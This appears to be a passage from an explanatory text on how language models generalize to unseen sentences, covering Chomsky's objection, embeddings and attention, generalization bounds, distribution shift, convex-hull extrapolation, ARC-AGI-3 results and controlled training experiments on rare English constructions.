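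When the transfer works, one training sentence can make many new sentences more likely. Six of the seven words in the sentence about the cat have a close substitute in the sentence about the dog, so swapping them in every combination gives 63 new sentences. With ten choices in each of the six places, there would be nearly a million. The number of possible sentences grows very fast with length, but so does the number of similar sentences that each training sentence makes more likely.

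Bengio and colleagues compared their model with the best n-gram models of the time on two collections of English. The Brown corpus, a mixture of texts and books, gave them 800,000 words for training, and Associated Press news gave them 14 million. These are the perplexities on test text:

| Collection | Best n-gram model | Neural network mixed with a three-word n-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus | 312 | 252 |
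| Associated Press news | 117 | 109 |

The best n-gram model on the Brown corpus already used a simple kind of similarity by sorting words into 500 classes. The network did better than that model even on its own, but mixing in predictions based on word counts always improved it. This suggests that counts and embeddings fail on different words, and that remembering particular phrases was still useful. The gain was smaller on the larger collection, though the researchers had time for only five passes through it, which took three weeks on 40 processors.

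### Colorless green ideas

Long before these experiments, the linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that statistics could not account for how people judge new sentences. His 1957 book *Syntactic Structures* compares two strings of words:

1. *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.*
2. *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.*

Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that a statistical model would rule both out as "equally 'remote' from English".

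Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this takes for granted that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever is missing from its data. That is true of raw counts, but the statistician I. J. Good had published a smoothing method, which he credited to Alan Turing, in 1953. Pereira then tested the claim with a model that predicts each word from the one before it by way of 16 hidden classes:

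P(word | previous word) = sum over classes c of P(c | previous word) × P(word | c)

Nobody defines the classes in advance. One class might contain words that nouns tend to follow. If "green" belongs to that class with a probability of 0.9, and "ideas" follows the class with a probability of 0.001, this class alone gives "ideas" a probability of 0.0009 after "green", even if the two words never appear together in the training text. The classes also reduce the number of parameters. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 400 million entries, while this model has about 640,000 parameters.

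After training on newspaper text, the model gave the first string about 200,000 times the probability of the second. This refutes Chomsky's claim that any statistical model would have to treat the two alike. The model had a limit on how many classes it could use, but no grammar rules or meanings.

The ratio is weaker evidence that similarity helped. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, repeated the test for his essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, using add-one smoothing without any classes. He trained on books from 1800 to 1954 so that the text could not contain Chomsky's sentence. His ratio was about 10,000. He also reports that every pair of neighbouring words in the sentence had occurred before. Add-one smoothing treats all missing pairs almost alike, so nearly all of his ratio must come from pairs that were present. Pereira's newspaper text may have contained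 some of those pairs too.

Linguists on Chomsky's side accept the calculation but dispute its importance. Adger (2017), in *The Autonomy of Syntax*, argues that the two strings differ only in degree in a statistical model, but people treat them as different in kind. For example, speakers read them aloud with different intonation and find the grammatical one easier to pick out against noise. He also cites Chomsky's argument about sentences such as "The man who … are here". The verb is wrong however many words fill the gap, but a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words will not detect the error if the gap is long enough. Pereira's model uses only one preceding word, so his ratio doesn't answer this argument.

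#### Probability and grammar

It is possible for a model to have learned a good deal about grammar even though its probabilities do not sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this by supposing that a writer starts with a message m and then expresses it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

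P(sentence) = sum over m and g of P(sentence | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

A sentence can be improbable because it contains an error or because few people would want to say what it means. The small version of GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because English writers seldom mention more than one moon.

This predicts that probability should be a better guide to grammar when the two sentences have nearly the same message. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, on standard sets of paired English sentences that differ in a small grammatical detail. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with the best of five scoring methods.

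### The argument from similarity

The case for expecting a model to handle a new sentence goes roughly like this:

1. Similar contexts tend to have similar continuations.
2. The model's representations capture the kind of similarity that matters for this.
3. The new sentence is similar, in that sense, to contexts in the training text.
4. So the model's prediction for the new sentence should be good.

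"Good" here means that the model gives high probability to what people would write, whether or not it is true. The argument also depends on the predictions changing gradually as the representations change. Bengio and colleagues therefore built their model from smooth functions. Otherwise, a tiny difference between the representations of "cat" and "dog" could produce completely different predictions.

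Whether similar contexts have similar continuations depends on what "similar" means. If it means sharing most of their words, there are exceptions. For example, "The capital of Austria is" and "The capital of Australia is" differ by one word but need different answers. If it means having similar continuations, the premise is true by definition, and the argument depends entirely on whether the model's representations capture that similarity. The argument is informative only if "similar" refers to something a model can work out from the context alone, such as its topic, its grammatical structure or the kinds of words in it.

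People seem to rely on structure more than on which words are neighbours. Adger describes an experiment in which he and Jennifer Culbertson taught English speakers an artificial language that used English words but put the modifier after the noun, as in "boxes big" or "boxes three". The participants then had to translate phrases with two modifiers, which they had not practised. They overwhelmingly chose "boxes big three", which keeps the adjective next to the noun as English does, over "boxes three big", which keeps "three big" in its English order. They extended the pattern using a similarity in structure that a table of word pairs does not record.

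Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that similar sentences get similar probabilities. In their pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, when the grammatical sentence had a high probability, the ungrammatical one usually did too. This correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose embeddings, taken from a separate model, were further apart. Some of this is expected, because the sentences in a pair share most of their words. The result also shows a drawback of relying on similarity, which is that a common sentence makes ungrammatical versions of it more likely too, and a good model still has to give the correct version a higher probability.

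#### Opposites and negation

"Hot" and "cold" are a standard problem for the idea that a word's surroundings determine its representation. Both words fit in "The soup was too …", and both appear near words such as "water", "weather" and "drink". A model that gave them the same embedding would predict many texts well, but it could not distinguish "The soup was too hot, so he", where the next word might be "waited", from "The soup was too cold, so he", where it might be "reheated".

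Embeddings can handle this because words can be similar in one respect and different in another. Let "hot" be (2, 1) and "cold" be (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so by this general measure they are fairly alike. A part of the network that uses only the first number will treat them identically, which is useful for predicting that a noun may follow. Another part can distinguish them by using only the second number. With weights of (0, 1) for "waited" and (0, −1) for "reheated", softmax gives "waited" a probability of 0.88 after "hot" and 0.12 after "cold".

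Training will separate the two words only if the text contains enough places where the difference between them affects what comes next. English text has plenty of these, in recipes, weather reports and hotel reviews. So opposites are a serious objection to the claim that words with close embeddings mean the same thing, but a weaker objection to the claim that a model can learn the distinctions it needs for prediction.

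The word "not" is harder to handle because it changes how the model must interpret other words. "The ferry was late, so she" and "The ferry was not late, so she" need different continuations, and no single embedding for "late" will suit both. Adding a fixed embedding for "not" won't work either, because it would shift "hot" and "cold" in the same direction, whereas "not hot" should move towards "cold" and "not cold" towards "hot". A model needs to represent whole contexts, so that one word can alter the effect of another.

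#### How attention makes a word depend on its context

Bengio and colleagues' network could combine only the last few words. GPT-3 and most later language models use an operation called attention, which updates the representation of each token with information from the tokens before it. Attention computes a score for how relevant each earlier token is. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the new information is the weighted average of those tokens' representations.

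"Cold" makes a convenient example, because it can be a temperature or an illness. Let the first number of an embedding stand for temperature and the second for illness, and let "cold" be (1, 1), "water" (2, 0) and "caught" (0, 2). In "the water was cold", the score between "cold" and "water" is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The score of "cold" with itself is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Equal scores give equal weights, so, leaving out the other words, the new representation of "cold" is:

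½ × (1, 1) + ½ × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5)

In "she caught a cold", the same calculation with "caught" gives (0.5, 1.5). "Cold" started with one embedding and now has two representations, each closer to the meaning that fits its sentence.

In a real model, learned matrices transform the embeddings before the model compares or averages them. GPT-3 does this with 96 separate sets of weights in each of its 96 layers. Each layer also has a network that can combine features in ways that averaging can't. This matters for negation because the network can respond to "not" and "hot" together differently from "not" and "cold" together. The model is therefore not limited to one fixed embedding for each word, though training isn't guaranteed to find the right way to treat "not".

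Attention also weakens Chomsky's argument about agreement. When Adger wrote in April 2017, he could cite a recurrent network, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time. Trained only to predict words, it did worse than chance on difficult cases of agreement. A model with attention can connect "man" directly to the verb across a long gap. GPT-3 can do this only within a fixed limit of 2,048 tokens, but relative clauses are almost never that long. Agreement is no longer a general objection to learning from prediction, although models still get some grammatical pairs wrong.

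#### Evidence from inside models

Researchers cannot tell from good predictions alone whether a model represents the similarity on which the argument depends. Interpretability researchers look for it directly by identifying features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as expected.

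Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They found that features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and that other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a word like "little" instead of "large". When they replaced smallness with heat, it answered with the word for "cold".

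This is better evidence than closeness between embeddings, because changing the features changed the answers. It also shows that a model can represent and use the relation between opposites, rather than confusing them. But the evidence covers a few well-chosen prompts, and the researchers write that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence does not establish that a model uses such general features whenever a new sentence requires them.

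#### Whether the new sentence is similar enough

The beekeeper sentence probably meets the remaining condition. After "The beekeeper left her spare gloves on the last", GPT-3 has to predict the next word. Its training text may have contained no sentences about a beekeeper leaving gloves anywhere, but it surely contained many about people leaving umbrellas, bags and phones on buses, trains and boats. If GPT-3 represents "gloves" as a small possession and "left … on" as forgetting something, those sentences make "bus", "train" and "ferry" likely here too, even though the owner is a beekeeper.

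Similarity helps much less with the Iouktas inscription. A request to translate it resembles requests to translate Greek dedications, but the words of those translations depend on the Greek, so a model can reuse only their style. Even for English, "similar enough" is vague, and the statistical guarantees that make it precise apply mainly to new text from the same source as the training text.

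## What it means to be near the training distribution

The training distribution is the probability of each possible text appearing in the source of a model's training data. A held-out test measures how well a model does on new text from the same distribution, and we can use statistics to estimate how reliable the result is.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions and gets 90% of them right. Its true accuracy is the average over every question the source could produce, weighted by how often the source produces it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the measured accuracy is off by t or more:

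P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of questions. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives:

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0136

So we can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of 90%. The formula doesn't include the size of the model or the number of possible questions, so we can use a fairly small test to estimate accuracy over a range of sentences far too large to search.

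The calculation makes some assumptions:

- The questions are independent. If all 10,000 come from 100 articles, the model may tend to get all the questions on an article right or all of them wrong. In the worst case there are really only 100 independent items, and the margin grows to 13.6 points.
- Nobody used the test to build or choose the model. If a developer tries 100 versions and reports the best one, a margin that covers all 100 is about 2 points. If the questions leaked into the training data, the calculation doesn't apply at all.
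- Users will ask questions from the same distribution as the test.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only average accuracy, so a model can pass the test and still fail completely on a rare kind of text. Suppose one question in 10,000 is about beekeeping, and the model gets every such question wrong. This lowers its true accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and there is a 37% chance that the test contains no beekeeping questions.

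Any particular long sentence, such as the one about the beekeeper's gloves, is much rarer than that. Applying the average to this sentence requires assuming that the model treats it like the more common sentences it resembles.

### Guarantees without a test set

Researchers can also derive a guarantee, called a generalization bound, from the training data alone. A held-out test already shows that a model generalizes, but a bound might help explain why. Deriving one is difficult because training picks the model for its fit to the training data, much as the developer above picked the best of 100 versions. Researchers solve this in a similar way, by widening the margin according to how many models training could have picked.

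The size of a compressed model gives a way of counting them. There are only 2^C different files of C bits, so a model that fits in such a file is one of at most 2^C candidates. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from this standard formula, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

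In this formula, m is the number of independent documents, Δ is the range of values the loss can take, and P(h) is the weight the researchers give the model h before seeing the data. They give a model that compresses to C bits a weight of roughly 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × C. The more a model can be compressed, the tighter the bound. If only one model is considered and it is fixed in advance, P(h) is 1 and the formula becomes a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality.

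This requires a lot of compression. With 10 million documents and a score between 0 and 1, the model has to fit in about 36 kilobytes to keep the extra term below 0.1. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore restricted the training of a GPT-2-sized model so that a short list of numbers could describe everything it had learned. The loss can also be infinite, which would make Δ infinite, so they mixed a little uniform probability into every prediction. They obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing. This guarantees that the model's perplexity is at most about 4,450, equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens, compared with about 50,000 for random guessing.

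That guarantee is weak, and it applies to a poor model that often produced ungrammatical text. A normally trained GPT-2 of the same size had a perplexity of about 20 on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76 bits. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it doesn't rule out that the model is worse than guessing.

#### Counting tokens instead of documents

A training set has far more tokens than documents, but the tokens in a document are not independent. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens anyway, using a theorem about sequences in which each item may depend on the ones before it. They could then use ordinary models that they had compressed only by rounding the parameters. These are their results for Meta's LLaMA2 models at 2 bits per parameter, on a text collection of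 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Equivalent perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 19 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 23 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 84 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 32,000 |

These bounds are much tighter, but they cover less. They limit the model's average loss when each token in the collection is drawn again from everything that people might have written there, with the text before it kept the same. As the researchers state, the bounds do not cover contexts that are missing from the collection, so they do not apply to "The beekeeper left her spare gloves on the last".

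They argue that the bound is still informative about generalization, because many different words could follow most contexts and a model can't have been trained on them all. They also found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the bounded quantity and the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. That supports using the quantity as an indicator, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to those tasks.

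Comparing GPT-2 with an n-gram model helps explain why language models generalize. When both could use only the previous four tokens, GPT-2's generalization bound was 7.9 bits, while the n-gram model's was 22.4, which is too high to guarantee anything. GPT-2 can use a long context without storing a separate count for each possible context, so its description stays short.

#### What the bounds imply for GPT-3

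Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tighten the bound on the same quantity. Their limit on the gap between training loss and true loss is roughly:

gap ≤ c × ln V + Σ × √c + √(2c) + rounding loss

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and c is the compressed size of the model per training token:

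c ≈ (parameters / training tokens) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2

The worked example uses a vocabulary of 50,000, one parameter for every 20 training tokens, and 3 bits per parameter. This makes c about 1/9 and the gap at most 1.8, in natural-log units. The training loss is about 2, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, a perplexity of 45. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

Finzi and colleagues also find that Σ and the rounding loss shrink as models grow, if the ratio of parameters to tokens stays the same. This only partly explains why larger models don't overfit more, because the largest term, c × ln V, doesn't shrink unless larger models also become more compressible. They have evidence that larger models are more compressible, but they can't fully explain why.

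GPT-3 had a much less favourable ratio, with 175 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens. At 3 bits per parameter, c is about 1.2 and the first term alone is about 13, so the bound is vacuous. These bounds can show that some models must generalize, but a vacuous bound is no evidence that a model fails to, since GPT-3 predicted held-out text well.

Later work has not made these generalization bounds tight in every case. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts features inside the model instead of parameters, and its bound for the smallest GPT-2 is 14.84 bits, barely below the 15.62 for guessing. A held-out test is still much more useful for finding out how well a particular model predicts.

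### When the text comes from another source

All these guarantees assume that the new text comes from the same source as the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask what happens when it doesn't. Their theorem is about classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, so here is a small task of that kind. "Sanctioned" can mean "punished" or "approved", and a classifier has to say whether it means "punished" in a given sentence. Its training sentences come from news, and we want to use it on legal documents. The bound is:

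error on legal text ≤ error on news + ½d + sampling term + λ

*The error on news* is how often the classifier is wrong on the kind of text it learned from.

The divergence *d* measures how different news and legal text are for classifiers of this type. Two such classifiers may disagree with each other more often on one kind of text than on the other. The largest difference between these two rates of disagreement, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½*d*.

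*The sampling term* allows for the fact that one has to estimate d from a limited number of sentences. These sentences don't need labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on news and legal text that any single classifier of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of this type can do well on both.

The proof is short. Call the trained classifier h and the best joint classifier h\*.

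1. On legal text, h is wrong at most as often as h\* is wrong there, plus how often h and h\* disagree there.
2. They disagree on legal text at most ½d more often than on news.
3. On news, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as the sum of their errors on news.

Adding these up gives the error of h on news, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h\*, which make up λ.

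Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of news sentences, ½d is 10 points and λ is 3 points. Without the sampling term, it should be wrong on at most 18% of legal sentences. The sampling term adds about 22 points, even with a million sentences from each source and a simple type of classifier with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 100. This raises the guaranteed maximum error to 40%.

With a more flexible type of classifier, the bound may be uninformative. One way to estimate the divergence is to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart, which would be easy with news and legal text because words like "hereinafter" appear mostly in contracts. If this classifier separates them perfectly, ½d is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. But the bound is only a worst case, and the original classifier might still work well, since "hereinafter" may be irrelevant to what "sanctioned"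 means.

It is useful mainly because it separates two ways text can be far from the training data. Legal sentences may look different from news sentences, which increases d, or sentences that look the same may have different right answers, which increases λ. For example, "The board sanctioned the payment" probably means approval in company minutes but might mean a penalty in a news report. A classifier that sees only the sentence can't get both right. One can estimate d from unlabelled text, but estimating λ requires correct answers from both sources, and nobody has correct translations of Linear A.

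### How to measure nearness

Researchers have measured how near a single text is to the training data in several ways. They may count how often its words or phrases occur there, compare its embedding with those of training documents, or use a model's loss on the text, assuming that a low loss indicates familiar material.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a text consists of an invented word, "florp", repeated fifty times. If the word isn't in the training data, the text is very far away by frequency. But after a few repetitions a language model will give a high probability to another "florp". If the first one adds 12 to the total loss and each of the others adds 0.1, the average loss is 0.34 per word, a perplexity of 1.4. By this measure the text is nearer than ordinary newspaper prose, on which GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5. Its embedding could be near or far, depending on how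 the embedding model represents nonsense.

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found that such disagreements also occur in ordinary cases. They compared two large training collections with the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of language tests, using measures of all three kinds. The measures did not correlate significantly with one another or reliably predict which tasks the models would do well on. Within a task, the questions a model answered correctly were no closer to their nearest training document than the ones it got wrong.

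Nearness did matter when the researchers kept the task the same. They asked a Pythia model, trained mostly on English, whether a forum post came from a site about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. It was more accurate on the English posts than on translations, and its accuracy tended to fall gradually as they translated more of each post.

Another test used the same kind of posts, but the task was to tell whether each was written before or after noon. The text was about as close to the training data as before, but accuracy was no better than chance, presumably because most posts contain almost no information about the time of day. A model's familiarity with the language can't make up for that.

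Yauney and colleagues don't claim to refute the idea that nearness helps. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the benchmark tasks may all have been so close to the training data that the remaining differences didn't matter. Their strongest correlation was in the expected direction, but it was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. By contrast, *LMD3* (2024) argues that nearness can explain much of the variation in performance with the right measure. It calls the general claim that models make predictions similar to their training data a "near truism".

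#### Does nearness explain success?

If "near" means that the model has a low loss on a text, then saying that the model predicts the text well because it is near is circular. Embeddings from another model give a better measure of nearness, but that model probably learned from similar text and may have the same weaknesses. Choosing the measure after seeing the results is also a problem, because when a model succeeds on a strange text, someone can nearly always find a respect in which the text was near.

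Researchers would have to define an independent measure from the training data and the new text before seeing the results of the model whose success it is supposed to explain. The measure would also have to account for the task, because a text can be close to the training data even when the answer can't be learned from that data, as with the posts from before and after noon. The Iouktas inscription is an extreme case, since even an exact copy in the training data would not supply a translation.

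Finally, the measure would have to predict what happens when nearness changes but difficulty stays the same. The translated forum posts come close to testing this, although translation can also change other things, such as the number of tokens per word. A stronger test, which Yauney and colleagues suggest for future work, would be to train models on collections built to be nearer to a task or further from it.

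### Interpolation and extrapolation

Many people describe nearness in terms of interpolation (filling in between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC-AGI tests, has argued that deep learning mostly interpolates. In his view, a neural network learns a smooth surface through its training examples, so it can handle new cases that lie between them on that surface but can't be relied on beyond it.

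Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object that interpolation almost never happens on the usual geometric definition. On that definition, a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

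The main theorem in "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" comes from a 1988 result by Bárány and Füredi. Suppose that N points and one new point are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that the new point falls inside the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. This threshold is about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions. At 12,288 dimensions, the size of GPT-3's embeddings, it has more than 1,800 digits.

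Real data isn't spread evenly through a ball, so the researchers also tested images. They took a network already trained to recognize pictures and looked at small random selections from the 512 numbers in its embeddings. This is the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Image collection | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
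| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 dimensions, practically every test image would be outside, though networks classify such images very well.

The experiments were on images, but an argument gives the same result for text. Each sentence can be described by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions a beekeeper, gloves or a ferry, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A point is inside the hull only if it is a weighted average of training points. A weighted average of such lists can equal (1, 1, 0) only if every list in it is (1, 1, 0). So every new combination of features is outside the hull, even when all the features are familiar. The beekeeper sentence and nearly everything else people write therefore count as extrapolation under this definition.

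This makes the convex hull a poor way to tell easy cases from hard ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out that, with complex enough data, a model has to extrapolate even on new examples from the training distribution. A point's distance from the hull could still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images all fall outside the hull but that the extent of extrapolation is "significant yet limited".

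#### Whether the theorem refutes Chollet

Much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of "interpolation". If training points are spaced around a circle, a new point on the circle between two neighbouring ones lies outside the polygon that the training points form. Reaching it is extrapolation by Balestriero and colleagues' definition, but interpolation by Chollet's, because the point is between known ones along the curve. Balestriero and colleagues show that their result holds even when the data lie on a single curve, as long as the curve winds through many dimensions.

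The theorem refutes the idea that networks succeed by staying inside the convex hull, but it does not refute Chollet's version. The weakness of his version is that nobody can see the surface a network has learned. If the only evidence that a new case lies on that surface is that the network got it right, then "interpolation" is as circular an explanation as "near". Testing the claim requires cases that people agree beforehand are new.

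### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed ARC-AGI as a test of that kind. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of a pattern and has to work out the rule. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out how each game works and what its goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

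Scores on the older versions of ARC-AGI rose quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary, Alberto recalls that ARC-AGI-2 had seemed much harder than ARC-AGI-1 a year and a half earlier. By the time he wrote, OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored over 90% on both but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't give the share of games solved. They depend on how many actions the system takes compared with a good human player, and the rule squares the ratio. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. These are some of the results from 2026:

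| When | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. It is for the foundation's standard set-up, in which a model can select notes to carry forward.

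The early failures show how a model can be misled by an input's resemblance to familiar examples. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that, in the foundation's analysis of 160 game runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, because there seemed to be bricks at the top and a paddle, and wasted its moves as a result. The new game looked like a familiar one but had different rules, just as "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of Austria is" look alike but have different answers.

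Not every low score was due to unfamiliarity. In the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by keeping the reasoning and summarizing old context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not be for the same games. Even so, changing the settings had a large effect without any further training. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and available to all users.

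A common objection to the high scores is that developers can train on similar puzzles. Keeping the test games secret prevents developers from training on them directly, but they can still study the published games and build thousands more in the same style. The secret games would then be near the training data. Preparation can also be too specific to help with new games. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software that people had written to help it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Training on many different games might well transfer better than hand-written software.

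The developers don't publish these models' training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from such practice. Even if most of it did, the models still had to generalize from the practice games to the secret ones. That takes more than recalling answers, but less than handling an entirely new kind of problem. The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months does show that systems built on neural networks can do these tasks.

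Chollet's claim about interpolation is harder to settle this way, because these systems try out moves and revise their reasoning. They could reach an unfamiliar solution through a series of familiar steps. Researchers need to control the training data to find out what the network itself has learned to generalize.

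## New words and constructions: what models learn without direct examples

Researchers can control what a model has seen by training it themselves. They remove every example of a construction from a collection of text, then train one model on the remaining text and another, in the same way, on the full collection. They test both models on the construction. If the first model does worse, the missing examples are the likely reason, provided that removing them did not change much else.

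The drawback of this method is that every removal means training a new model from the beginning, so these experiments use small models.

A model that handles a construction it never saw in training must have learned it from indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) takes this term from research on how children learn language. Direct evidence for a construction is an example of it, while indirect evidence is other text from which a learner can infer that the construction is acceptable. For example, "The dogs bark" and "I saw the dogs in the park" are indirect evidence for "The dogs in the park bark".

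### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers normally put a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days", and don't use "a" with a plural noun. Yet they accept "a beautiful five days", which breaks both patterns. They reject "a five beautiful days" and "a blue five pencils".

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this construction without seeing it. They used BabyLM, a collection of 100 million tokens that includes children's books, film subtitles and speech to children. This is closer to the amount a person might hear and read while growing up than GPT-3's training run, which was 3,000 times as long. A search program found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of the utterances. The researchers trained models of 97 million parameters with and without those examples.

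The test had 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable, and none of their key phrases were in the training text. Each phrase had four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these were "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model got an item right only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. If each comparison were a coin toss, a model would get 1 item in 16 right, or 6.25%.

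The score was the model's probability for the phrase, compared with what the frequencies of its words alone would predict:

score = (1 / number of tokens) × ln(P(phrase | text before it) / P(phrase from word frequencies))

Suppose a phrase of five tokens has a probability of e⁻³⁰ in its context and e⁻⁴⁵ from word frequencies. The log probabilities differ by 15, so the score is 15/5, or 3. The score has to account for word frequencies because removing sentences also changes how common each word is.

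| Model | Items right |
|---|---|
| Trained on all of BabyLM | about 70% |
| Trained without the construction | 47% |
| N-gram models of two and four words | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B | 83% |

The last two models learned from unfiltered text. The researchers scored them by plain log probability because they didn't have the word frequencies.

Direct examples help considerably, but a model without any still gets nearly half the items right. Some general knowledge of English would be enough to beat 6.25%, so Misra and Mahowald also made a harder comparison. They changed every example in the training text to an order that English doesn't allow, such as "five beautiful a days". The resulting model got about 43% right on the correct order, which it had not seen, but only 37% on the order it was trained on. Something else in the training text must have favoured the correct order.

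The search program may have missed some examples. It found 17 of the 18 examples in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. To test the effect of a few stray examples, they added 300 phrases with an incorrect word order to the training text, and the results hardly changed.

#### Removing the related phrases

Misra and Mahowald next removed both the construction itself and more common phrases that might have helped the model learn it. They added other text to keep the total number of tokens the same.

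| Phrases they removed | Example | Number | Effect on the score of the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, number and noun after any determiner | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A" with "few", "couple" or "dozen" | a few plums | 55,373 | Large drop |
| All phrases that treat an amount as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough adjectives after "a" to make them no commoner there than numbers | a warm coat | 571,874 | Large drop |
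| A random selection, as a control | any other text | 571,874 | Small drop |

Surprisingly, the first row made no difference, even though "the usual forty dollars" looks most like the missing construction. The phrases in the next two rows resemble it less obviously. "A few plums" and "6 months is a long time" both treat several things as a single amount, as "a beautiful five days" does.

The effect of adjectives after "a" may simply reflect how often they appear there. In BabyLM, adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which would lead a model to prefer "a beautiful five" to "a five beautiful" even if it had learned nothing about amounts. The four-word n-gram model was also sensitive to this change, but hardly to the others. The effect of the phrases about amounts is therefore the best evidence for a more abstract generalization.

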